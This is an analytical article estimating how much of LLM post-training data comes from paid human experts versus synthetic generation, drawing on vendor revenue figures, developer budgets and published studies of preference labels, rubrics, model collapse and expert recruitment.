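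This growth also makes annualised revenue a poor guide to what customers have bought. Annualised revenue, or run rate, usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, puts Mercor's run rate at $760 million at the end of 2025, more than double what the company took in during that year. Treating that run rate as the year's revenue would more than double the estimate of expert work done. Sacra estimates that the run rate reached $3 billion at the end of October 2026, already above the $2.8 billion that Mercor had forecast for the end of the year.

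### From revenue to hours and tasks

Two thirds of $614 million is about $409 million. If experts earn $100 an hour on average, this pays for 4.1 million hours of work, and if a task takes 10 hours, it pays for about 410,000 tasks. Both the hourly pay and the length of a task are assumptions. (Together they give an expert $1,000 per task, the same amount as in the invented pipeline, but at Mercor's margin the developer would pay about $1,500.)

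The calculation in full is

$$N = \frac{R \, f \, s \, t}{w \, h}$$

where $N$ is the number of training tasks, $R$ is gross revenue, $f$ is the fraction of revenue that comes from model developers, $s$ is the contractors' part, $t$ is the fraction of their work that goes into training, $w$ is hourly pay and $h$ is the hours per task. The simple version sets $f$ and $t$ to 1. Other defensible choices give very different results.

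| | Low | Simple version | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue counted | $559 million | $614 million | $559 million |
| Contractors' part | 60% | Two thirds | 70% |
| Fraction of work for training | Half | All | All |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $100 | $20 |
| Hours per task | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Hours of work for training | 1.1 million | 4.1 million | 19.6 million |
| Training tasks | 28,000 | 410,000 | 19.6 million |

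The highest estimate is 700 times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from hourly pay and hours per task. The $20 hourly rate is the starting pay advertised by Data Annotation Tech, a subsidiary of the vendor Surge AI, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI* (2025). It is probably too low for Mercor's lawyers and doctors but a reasonable lower limit for the industry.

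The number of hours per task matters even more, because tasks involve such different kinds of work. Lyu and colleagues' physicians needed five and a half minutes per rubric, and at that rate 4.1 million hours would be enough for roughly 45 million rubrics. An expert who builds a realistic legal assignment from scratch, with documents and a grader, might need a week.

An analyst who mistook Mercor's gross revenue of $614 million for net revenue, which is what it keeps after paying its contractors, would infer gross revenue of $1.8 billion and triple the estimate to 12 million hours.

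The number of people in a vendor's network doesn't show how many hours they worked. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), in which Mercor's chief executive announced the company's latest funding, claims "more than five million experts in our network" and describes them as getting paid to train models. If 4.1 million hours of work in half a year were split evenly among five million people, each would have worked 49 minutes and earned about $82. More likely, a much smaller group did most of the work, and most of the network did little or nothing. About 4,100 people working full time for six months would supply the same 4.1 million hours.

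### What else the money pays for

Mercor's revenue comes from evaluation as well as training. A developer may buy a set of difficult legal questions to test a model and keep them out of the training data, since a model that has trained on a test gives misleading results on it. Foody mentions evaluation alongside post-training throughout his statement but gives no figure for either, so the table's assumption that half the work goes to training is a guess.

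Some of the work also reaches more than one developer. Mercor's website lists "off-the-shelf data", which a vendor can sell to several customers. An hour of expert work on such a dataset appears once in Mercor's accounts but could contribute to the training data of several models. Dividing a vendor's hours among its customers would then underestimate the hours behind each customer's data.

Models may also do part of the vendor's work. Foody reports that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries. Vendor revenue therefore doesn't measure human labour alone, and data from a human-data company can include synthetic parts. The spending ratio doesn't mean that models produce three quarters of the data, because employee salaries exclude contractors' pay and Foody attributes the benefit to staff doing their jobs better.

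RL environments make the human share even harder to estimate. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that environments for computer use require a lot of routine software engineering, such as building copies of websites for the model to practise on. Developers find this slow and outsource much of it. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it would buy Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. If a programmer builds a copy of an accounting program and an accountant then writes 200 tasks in it, both are paid human contributors, but only the accountant contributes knowledge of accounting.

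Mercor expects to keep more of each dollar of revenue. 茄子 gives its gross margin as 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, with forecasts of 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. A 46% margin would leave at most 54 cents of each dollar for experts, compared with about 67 cents now. Revenue would then have to rise by almost a quarter for experts to earn the same total, so an analyst who keeps assuming that they receive two thirds of revenue will overestimate their hours by more each year.

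Mercor also expects startups and large companies outside the AI industry to bring in more revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, and foundation-model makers to account for less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, reports that the company plans an Asian office and an effort to win Chinese model developers as clients. The 91% figure applies to the first half of 2026 and, if Mercor's forecasts are right, will soon be out of date.

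### Other vendors and total demand

Surge AI is harder to measure because it is private and for years took no outside funding. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates that the company reached $1.2 billion in annualised revenue in 2024, with growth mainly from about twelve frontier developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives revenue of $1.4 billion, apparently for 2025, but cites no documents. Surge's margin is unknown. TBPN Digest describes contractors getting $800 of every $1,000, but only as an illustration.

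Estimates of Scale AI's 2024 revenue differ by more than $500 million, which is more than Mercor's entire revenue in 2025. Bloomberg reported about $870 million, while SemiAnalysis puts the figure above $1.4 billion. SemiAnalysis adds that Meta has since absorbed most of Scale, which was once among the developers' largest data contractors. This gave other vendors a chance to win Scale's customers, and some of Mercor's growth is probably work that would otherwise have gone to Scale.

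Total spending on expert data has almost certainly grown since 2024, rather than just moving between vendors. Surge, Mercor and Scale together had revenue of $2.1 to $2.6 billion that year, using annualised figures for Surge and Mercor and depending on which figure for Scale is right. Sacra estimates that Mercor alone had a run rate of $3 billion in October 2026. If 91% of that still came from model developers, they were paying Mercor $2.7 billion a year, so they would be spending at least as much on the three vendors as in 2024 even if Surge and Scale had lost every customer. Surge is, by all accounts, still large. The comparison leaves out smaller vendors and relies on one firm's estimate for October.

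Annotators' hours may not have grown as fast as spending. If a developer replaces general annotators at $20 an hour with specialists at $100, it spends five times as much for the same number of hours. Demand for expertise would still increase, but the amount of human-made data could stay the same or shrink.

### Developers' budgets

Budgets show the same spending from the buyer's side. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says OpenAI forecast spending about $500 million on training data, apparently in 2026, falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. PC Gamer suggests the fall could reflect more training on AI-generated data. Alternatively, the budget may consist largely of licences for news archives and other existing text, which OpenAI might need less of later. In that case, spending on experts could rise while the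 total falls.

Either way, $500 million is small next to OpenAI's other research costs. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI spent $34bn on AI last year, says Financial Times* (2026) puts research and development spending at about $19 billion for 2025. The $500 million forecast for data is 2.6% of that, though the two figures are for different years.

The forecast also looks low compared with vendor revenue. Half of the $500 million is $250 million, or 45% of what all foundation-model makers paid Mercor in the first half of 2026. That $250 million would also have to cover OpenAI's spending on Surge, other vendors and content licences. It could be enough if other developers account for most of Mercor's sales. OpenAI may also book some expert work under another heading, such as evaluation or research services, or it may have spent more than it planned.

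The best-known figure for spending on RL environments comes from TechCrunch, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Anthropic may not have spent that much, and a large part of an environment can be software and model-written tasks rather than human work. But if Anthropic did spend close to $1 billion, its environment budget would exceed the total revenue of most data vendors.

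A developer's data budget puts a rough upper limit on how much human text it can commission. At an invented price of $50 for a 500-token answer, $500 million buys 10 million answers, or 5 billion tokens. Suppose OpenAI's post-training also used 70 billion tokens of model-written text, the most that NVIDIA could have used for SFT on Nemotron 3 Ultra. Commissioned human text would then make up at most 6.7% of the total, even if OpenAI spent the entire data budget on it. If OpenAI instead spent the money on expert tasks of 1,000 tokens at $1,000 each, the share would be 0.7%.

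Both percentages are probably too high for a single year's purchases, because part of the budget goes to other things and the 70 billion tokens leave out reinforcement learning. They could be too low mainly because developers keep old data. Two years of purchases at the same rate would raise the first limit to 12.5%. The limit also doesn't cover human text that OpenAI gets for free, such as users' prompts. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that commissioned human writing is a small minority of the tokens at OpenAI, and probably at the other large developers, which face similar prices.

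### Comparing the cost of data and compute

Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* adds up the estimated 2024 revenue of major data vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. It compares the total with the reported cost of compute for six models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2. By this estimate, data cost about 3.1 times as much as compute.

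The two sides of this comparison don't cover the same thing. The vendors' revenue includes work for companies whose models are not among the six, and it comes from evaluation as well as training. The compute figure covers only each model's final training run, not failed runs, smaller experiments or hardware purchases. Zhu and Kang state this restriction, but the title of their post is easy to read as a claim about the whole cost of developing a model. Both mismatches raise the ratio. Including smaller vendors and in-house annotators, or using the higher estimate for Scale, would raise it further.

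Anthropic's recent accounts show how much the restriction to final runs matters. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. If human data cost 3.1 times that much, Anthropic would have spent more than $18 billion on it in six months, more than its revenue of $16.3 billion. But buying everything Mercor sold to all customers in that period would have cost Anthropic only about a tenth of what it spent on compute for training, research and internal use.

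The narrower claim could still be true. Suppose Anthropic spent $500 million on human data and environments in those six months, half of the annual sum it had reportedly discussed. The ratio of 3.1 would then hold if its final training runs cost about $160 million, or 2.7% of the $5.93 billion. Anthropic hasn't published the real percentage. Whether human data costs more than compute therefore depends almost entirely on how much of a developer's experimentation counts as training cost.

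Zhu and Kang also calculate that data costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute most of that growth in data costs to Mercor and don't expect it to continue. The factor of 88 is hard to reconcile with total spending. If the vendors' combined revenue was about $2.1 billion in 2024, it would have been only $24 million in 2023, when Scale and Surge were both already established suppliers. The number is probably an average of the companies' individual growth rates, in which a startup that began with almost no revenue counts as much as Scale.

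Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume a price of $100 per data point. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning and cost $500,000 in compute. At $100 each, the samples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, cost $360 in compute and used 600 annotations, which would have cost $60,000, or about 167 times as much. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than compute in both cases if the real price were $10.

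The real price per sample could be lower than Zhu and Kang's figure of $100. For MiniMax-M1, data would cost as much as compute at $3.57 per sample. Problems from public contests cost nothing to commission, so a price below $3.57 is plausible for a set that uses many of them. Zhu and Kang apply the $100 figure only to human labelling, not to distillation from another model. Their case studies therefore estimate what it would cost to have people make all the data, not what the developers paid. The compute figures also exclude the earlier training of the models that both projects started from.

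### From spending to a share

Estimating the human share from spending also requires knowing how much data the developer got from models, which can't be inferred from vendor revenue. In the earlier simple estimate of 410,000 tasks, 91% belong to model developers. Dividing those equally among the five customers that Mercor has named gives each about 74,000 tasks, on the generous assumption that all of them are for training.

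A developer would pay Mercor the same amount for these tasks however it used them, but their share of the training data would depend on what it combined them with. If it mixed them into an SFT set the size of NVIDIA's, with 9.0 million examples, they would make up 0.8% of the items. If it added them to a pool of 265,617 software environments, the number Kili gives for Microsoft, they would make up 22%. If it used them for reinforcement learning alongside only 3,500 other problems, as many as NVIDIA's coding specialist trained on, they would make up 95%.

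Spending also doesn't show how developers use the tasks after delivery. A developer might reject half of them, use a tenth as seeds for a million synthetic variants, or train on each one for many more attempts than usual. Growing revenue is good evidence that developers still find experts worth their much higher price, but it can't establish that experts supply a growing share of the training signal, because the amount of synthetic data may be growing faster.

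## Choosing human or synthetic data for each stage

Whether experts are worth their higher price depends on the stage of training. In Lambert's assessment, synthetic data has largely replaced human data for SFT answers, the picture for preference data is mixed, and evaluation still needs people to establish what counts as right. Developers use models wherever models are more reliable than the people they could hire, and use people for work at the limit of what models can do.

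### Example answers

Medicine is a good test of whether people should still write SFT answers, since physicians know far more than general annotators. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, then scored each version on 1,000 others using physicians' rubrics. SFT on expert answers scored 20.4%, while reinforcement learning against physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Reinforcement learning against a judge's score from 1 to 10, with no rubric, reached only 23.9%, so the training method explains part of the gap, but the rubrics probably explain most of it.

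According to *Rubricon*, the experts' own answers in HealthBench don't score highly on the experts' criteria. A physician writing an answer probably leaves out things they would list if asked what a good answer must contain. If so, a developer gets more for its money by hiring physicians to write criteria than to write answers.

Human answers are still useful for tasks where no model can produce a good answer. On other tasks they can make the model worse, because SFT teaches it to imitate the human answer even when it could have written a better one.

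### Noise and bias in preference labels

Lambert's rule of thumb, that human preference labels are noisy with little bias and synthetic ones the reverse, matters because more data reduces noise but does nothing about bias. Suppose each annotator picks the better of two answers with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of an odd number $n$ of annotators is then right with probability

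$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If annotators make independent errors and each is right on 70% of pairs, a majority vote is right on 84% of pairs with five annotators and 95% with fifteen. An LLM judge that is right on 85% of pairs and always wrong on the rest for the same reason, such as a preference for long answers, stays at 85% even with fifteen votes. Developers rarely buy fifteen labels for one pair, but a reward model averages over labels in a similar way when it learns from thousands of comparable pairs. The annotators' random mistakes largely cancel out, but the reward model learns the judge's preference for length.

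A developer that buys too few human labels will see its reward model barely improve, and can fix this by buying more. Biased synthetic labels are harder to notice. If the judge scoring the model has the same bias as the labels, the scores keep rising, and the developer may only learn about the bias from users.

Academic studies generally find that synthetic preference labels work about as well as human ones, yet Lambert reports that leading developers treat their human preference data as a major competitive advantage. He suggests that the value may lie in the prompts and implicit feedback that come with the labels, or that human labels give finer control over a product's behaviour and personality, though he says nobody has studied the second possibility.

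### What a fixed budget buys

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data on equal budgets, whereas most comparisons use equal numbers of examples and ignore the difference in price. They trained three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, helpful chat and summarising Reddit posts. Each model went through SFT on the better answer from every preference pair, then DPO on the pairs.

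The human pairs came from existing datasets. For the synthetic pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters played both user and assistant, with a random persona for variety, and wrote two versions of the last answer. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two versions 32 times, with their order randomised, and the majority decided the label. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human pair cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. A synthetic pair cost about 1.0 cents for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarisation.

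| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarisation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

An LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is how often it preferred the trained model's answer. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget common to both. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, after which the win rate levelled off or fell.

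HelpSteer3, the best human dataset for helpfulness, barely changed the models' performance at budgets of $1,000 or less. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 0.59 with human data and 0.72 with synthetic data.

Synthetic data's lead at small budgets comes mostly from quantity. Banerjee and colleagues call the human datasets at those budgets too small to train on meaningfully. In their table, $13,000 buys about 10,000 human pairs and $100 buys about as many synthetic helpfulness pairs, so the two can also be compared at equal quantity. On helpfulness, 10,000 human pairs beat every amount of synthetic data for two of the three models, so each human pair was more useful there. On summarisation, about 5,000 synthetic pairs brought most of the improvement, and 10,000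 human pairs never reached the synthetic peak, so synthetic summaries were probably better training data pair for pair, as well as cheaper.

Human data can make a model worse when it replaces a skill the model already has. Qwen's win rate on summaries was 0.41 before any training, fell to 0.20 after 230 human pairs, and took about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to recover. Too much synthetic data also did damage. When the synthetic budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 0.88 to 0.79, and the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues recommend tracking that share as an easily measured warning sign.

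The choice of human source mattered too. SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, left all three models worse than before training. Restricting it to a few well-run forums and to clear differences in score didn't help. Reddit comments score well for being funny or visible as well as for being helpful, so these human labels are still biased. Lambert's rule works better for annotators who follow instructions, but even they share some biases. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research in which an assertive style influenced annotators' judgements.

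### The cost ratio and its effect on mixing

At $1.30 and one cent, a human helpfulness pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one. If a developer spends a fraction $\alpha$ of its budget on human pairs and the rest on synthetic pairs, the ratio of their numbers is

$$\frac{n_{\text{human}}}{n_{\text{synthetic}}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{synthetic}}}{c_{\text{human}}} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{1}{130}$$

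where $c$ is the cost of one pair. With 90% of the money going to people, the first fraction is 9, and the dataset still has 14.4 synthetic pairs for each human one. Equal numbers would require spending 99.2% of the budget on people. For summarisation, where the cost ratio is about 67 to 1, a 90% human budget gives 7.4 synthetic pairs per human pair.

The ratio of 130 depends heavily on how carefully the synthetic pipeline checks its labels. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 cost of the synthetic helpfulness data because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. With a single vote, which would have matched the majority 92% of the time, the ratio would be about 2,800 to 1. If the judge still voted 32 times but each human label cost $10, a price Lambert considers realistic, the ratio would be 980 to 1.

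Banerjee and colleagues also trained models on mixtures, spending 95 to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs. On average, the mixtures almost never beat the better of the two sources used alone. Llama's summaries had win rates of 0.52 to 0.56 with mixed data, lower than with either source alone. This may be because each source dilutes the other.

The study has several limits. Its human labels came from crowdworkers and Reddit users, and almost anyone can judge a chat answer or a summary of a Reddit post, so an expert would add little. In law or medicine, an expert's label could contain information that the synthetic judge doesn't have. The models were also small, and one weak generator wrote all the synthetic answers, so a better generator might raise the maximum performance achievable with synthetic data.

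The automated judge is another weakness. Banerjee and colleagues checked it against two of their team members on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one 72% of the time and the other 76%, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarisation, the judge's instructions put conciseness ahead of coverage, and models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries that were, on average, less than half as long as those from models trained on human data. That may explain part of the synthetic-data models' lead, although the averages include models trained on only a few hundred human pairs, which still produced long-winded summaries.

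### Sending hard cases to people

The poor results for mixtures apply to human pairs that were not chosen for difficulty. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that uses human effort only where the model's labels are likely to be wrong.

GPT-4o first labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on those labels. Xu and colleagues then rank the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o chose than the one it rejected. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern, so it is probably right. A large negative gap means the label contradicts the pattern, and the method reverses it without human review. People label pairs in the uncertain region near the bottom of the ranking. The next round's training set includes several copies of these human labels, along with the model labels that seem most reliable.

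Human labels for 6 to 7% of the data raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% on a chat dataset and from 78.8% to 88.0% on a summarisation dataset. Xu and colleagues also used the labels to train models with DPO, and a judge compared these models with an SFT-only model.

| Source of the labels | Win rate, chat | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling 6–7% at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
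| GPT-4o, with people labelling 6–7% chosen as hard | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Two further tests help explain why ordinary mixing does so little. Five rounds of this process with no human labels left chat accuracy at about 75%, where it began. Accuracy also stayed at about 75% when people labeled the hard cases but the method neither repeated their labels nor dropped doubtful model labels. It reached 87.7% when the method did both. A few correct labels apparently have little effect among many wrong ones unless the developer gives them extra weight.

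The accuracy figures may be too optimistic. Banerjee and colleagues mention that human agreement on the original chat data was only 63%. A reward model can't predict inconsistent labels with 90% accuracy, so the labels that Xu and colleagues treated as correct were probably cleaner than ordinary annotation. The gain would likely be smaller if the people labelling the hard cases disagreed as often as crowdworkers usually do.

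Lambert cites Miranda and colleagues (2025) and Xu and colleagues for the conclusion that, on broader evaluations that include reasoning, the best results come from sending difficult items to people and most others to a model. This reduces spending on human labels but gives each one more influence. If people label 6% of a dataset and a reward model trained on their answers labels the rest, each human label helps determine about sixteen others. A careless or dishonest annotator would therefore do more damage than in a dataset labelled entirely by people.

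### Rubrics and tasks

Experts' rubrics cost much more than preference labels, so replacing them would save more. In a comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, physicians' rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer in view led to 35.9%, and rubrics that a model wrote without one led to 32.0%. The 1.1-point difference between the first two could easily be chance. But the reference answer is itself a form of expert input, so this result supports having a model turn an expert's answer into criteria and doesn't show that a developer can do without the expert.

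Using a stronger model to generate the rubrics made up for most of the effect of lacking reference answers. In a separate test without reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 31.9% for rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model. Gunjal and colleagues worked at Scale AI, which sells human data, so they had no commercial reason to understate the value of human rubrics.

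Generated rubrics seem weakest at anticipating mistakes. The trained model scored 37.2% both with and without the criteria about pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that predicting a model's worst errors takes human experience that the generator lacks. *RubricRAG* (2026) also reports that models captured some of the general intent of human rubrics but missed their fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria. Showing rubrics for similar questions to the generator brought its wording closer to the experts' but did not improve its meaning as much.

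*Rubricon* tests whether generated rubrics rank answers in the same order as experts' rubrics do. The pipeline drafts five rubrics with GPT-5.1 and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria for whatever the draft missed and removes any that weak or evasive answers can satisfy. When each rubric ranked answers from eight other models, the mean rank correlation with the experts' rubrics was 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Very roughly, the two rubrics put a given pair of answers in the same order 65% of the time.

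Two experts who wrote rubrics independently wouldn't agree perfectly either. In Lyu and colleagues' study, physicians agreed on about 70% of pairs, though on different data and without rubrics. The expert rubrics also had faults, and *Rubricon* left out one benchmark's chemistry questions because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

Generated rubrics can still be good enough to train on. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored 20.5% higher on physicians' criteria than it had before training, and 4.5% higher than the same model trained on rubrics from the best rival method. No version was trained on experts' rubrics, so the experiment doesn't measure any loss from using generated ones. *Rubricon* recommends that experts always review the output, which takes much less time than writing rubrics from scratch.

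The evidence on complete RL tasks is less direct. NVIDIA's office-work specialist improved greatly after training on tasks from a data vendor, which shows that such tasks work, but generated tasks might have worked as well. The case for generated tasks is strongest where software can check the result, because bad tasks are then usually easy to spot: either no attempt passes or every attempt does. If a generated legal assignment has an unrealistic premise, the model's reward still rises normally, and the fault appears when a lawyer tries to use the model for real work.

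### Evaluation

LLM judges can score far more answers than people can, but someone has to check that the scores are valid. The studies that favour synthetic data also depend on people for this. Gunjal and colleagues measured success with physicians' criteria, and Banerjee and colleagues compared their judge with human readers before relying on it.

Without such a check, a developer could train on one model's judgements and evaluate with a similar model that shares its errors. This is the hardest wrong choice to detect, because the evaluation would miss those same errors. A few hundred answers graded by independent experts are enough to find a large bias, but not one that appears rarely.

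### Model collapse

A common objection to synthetic data is that models trained on their own output get worse with each generation. Researchers call this model collapse, after experiments by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). The rarest material disappears first, and small mistakes can build up.

Suppose one in a thousand of a model's answers mentions a rare side effect, and the developer trains the next model only on 1,000 random answers from the first. The chance that none of them mentions the side effect is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. If the developer repeats this and each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, mentions of the side effect can become more common by luck, but once they disappear they can't return. The chance that they have disappeared after five generations is about 73%.

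This depends on each generation replacing the last one's data entirely. If the developer keeps the original human text in every training set, the side effect may become a smaller part of the mix but never drops out. Using several different teachers also helps, since they are unlikely to have lost the same facts. Deduplication stops one common answer from crowding out the others, and quality filters remove errors before the next model can copy them, but a filter can't restore a fact that no answer contains.

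Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry" because it mostly affects models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output. Frontier developers generally train differently, taking prompts from real users and using automatic checks that bring in information from outside the model. Severe collapse therefore seems unlikely in their post-training, but they publish too little about their filtering for outsiders to be sure.

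A milder loss of variety can happen within a single generation. *It's All Training* reports that one large model, when asked for questions, kept returning to a narrow range of phrasings even when the instructions varied. It instead used a separately trained question writer and controlled features such as the type of question, its difficulty and the kind of user. The paper's models still did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge because the seed articles didn't cover it. Banerjee and colleagues' generator also fell back on a few templates whatever its persona, and they had to discard many near-identical conversations. Developers can recognize this loss of variety by repeated phrases and a win rate that stops improving as the dataset grows.

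### Will developers still need experts?

Data vendors argue that better models will increase the need for experts. Foody says "the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds" as models become more capable. He argues that professional work depends on knowing how people do a task and how a particular company wants it done, and that no model inherently has either kind of knowledge. Foody has a commercial interest in this argument, which he made while announcing $750 million of new investment in Mercor. Mercor's growing revenue doesn't show that developers will still need experts in five years.

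Some of the reasons to believe this don't come from vendors. As a model improves, more of its remaining errors are ones that it and similar models can't recognise, so people have to find them. Xu and colleagues' method made no progress without people, and adding a small number of human labels then improved the results a great deal. *Rubricon* similarly argues that better models will write better rubrics for grading, but that the flaws in the answers will also get subtler. Lambert, who doesn't sell annotation, expects that AI feedback will never fully replace human data. On this view, each hour of expert work becomes more valuable because it corrects mistakes that can't be corrected any other way.

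The opposing argument is that human labour costs about the same each year, while models become cheaper and better. The rubrics GPT-4o wrote without a reference answer came within 0.6 points of physicians' rubrics, and newer models can presumably do better. Developers are also finding ways to improve a model without a stronger teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the model is given a hint that it won't have in real use, then learns to give the same answer without it. Lambert describes how Cursor, a maker of coding software, trained its Composer 2.5 model this way. A judge looked for common bugs in the model's attempts and inserted a hint wherever it found one. At DeepSeek, the model in training already judges its own attempts. If models can write the tasks, find the mistakes and grade the corrections, experts would be needed only to set goals and check a sample of the results.

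These positions are compatible if people make a shrinking share of the data while each contribution matters more. The studies of hard cases and rubrics fit that description best, but they don't establish what happens at the frontier. Gunjal and colleagues used a strong model's rubrics to train a much weaker one, so the strong model already had most of the knowledge the weaker one needed to learn. A frontier developer has no stronger model to write the rubrics. Experts may matter most in this situation, which the published experiments don't cover.

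An experiment on a frontier model could settle much of the dispute. A developer would make five copies of one model before its final reinforcement learning, then train them in a field without automatic checks, such as law. Four copies would each get a different combination of expert or generated tasks and expert or generated rubrics. The fifth would use generated tasks and rubrics that experts had corrected only in difficult cases. Every copy would get the same total budget for data and compute, since an equal number of tasks would hide the price difference. Lawyers who had not worked on the training data would then compare the results on new assignments, without knowing which copy had produced them.

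The developer would also have to record how much expert data was used to train the model that generated the synthetic tasks. Otherwise, a good result might only show that expert data collected earlier can replace new expert data.

One round of the experiment would show which source is better now, but the dispute is about the future, so the developer would need to repeat it with its next model or two. If the advantage of expert data grows, the vendors are right. If it shrinks towards zero and the lawyers can no longer tell the copies apart, developers will have little reason to keep paying experts for tasks and rubrics in that field.

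## How expert data are commissioned and checked by vendors

The data vendor is usually the first company able to catch mistakes in experts' tasks and rubrics. Vendors keep most of their contracts and quality reports confidential, so the best public descriptions of the process come from published datasets whose makers recruited and checked experts in much the same way. Many of these datasets are benchmarks for models.

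### From the order to the first draft

A developer starts with a specification that sets the subject, the form of the tasks, what counts as a correct answer, and often how hard the tasks should be for its current model. For medical dosing questions, the developer might order 1,000 emergency cases, each with a patient's data, a reference answer and at least seven grading criteria.

Reviewers rarely correct a bad specification, because they use it as their standard. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while they labelled training data, then reversed the priority for the final evaluation. An annotator who followed the first instruction would sometimes have chosen the less truthful answer, and a reviewer using the same instruction would have approved it.

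Someone could also tamper with the instructions given to annotators. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could read and, in some cases, edit. An altered file could have influenced every annotator who read it. Business Insider reported no such tampering, and Scale disabled public sharing.

The vendor then recruits people and checks who they are. For OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts needed at least four years in their occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* describes how Mercor uses AI to screen and interview candidates.

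Plaintiffs in lawsuits against Mercor claim that the company collected background checks, monitored contractors' computers, and shared what it gathered with clients, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. They also claim that some of the material used to train clients' models may belong to other companies. That could happen if, for instance, a lawyer based a task on an employer's contract. Mercor calls the claims speculative. Such monitoring would help to catch impostors and copied text, but it wouldn't show whether the answer to a dosing question is right.

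Identity checks can also fail to stop a determined applicant. The US Justice Department said in June 2025 that North Korean IT workers had used stolen and false identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Data vendors also hire remotely, and at a much faster rate than most employers.

Applicants then take qualification tests. OpenAI screened the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT partly by how often their judgements matched those of its own researchers. This keeps out careless applicants, but it also selects people who share the researchers' views, including any mistaken ones.

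Accepted experts then write the tasks, rubrics or environments. Question writers for GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, earned bonuses when other experts answered their questions correctly and when skilled people from other fields got them wrong. The first bonus discourages wrong or ambiguous questions, and the second discourages easy ones.

### Review by other experts

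Each GPQA question went to a second expert, who answered it before seeing the writer's solution and then suggested changes. After the writer revised the question, a third expert answered and reviewed it in the same way. Three non-experts also tried each question, with unrestricted web access.

The reviewing experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% excluding cases where they later recognised a clear mistake of their own. The non-experts chose it 34% of the time. About a quarter of the answers therefore remained in some dispute among specialists, even with a review process far more careful than most.

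Answering a question without seeing the solution is a stronger test than reading the solution, because reviewers who have seen an answer tend to look for reasons to accept it. It also takes much longer than the few minutes per rubric that Lyu and colleagues' physicians spent.

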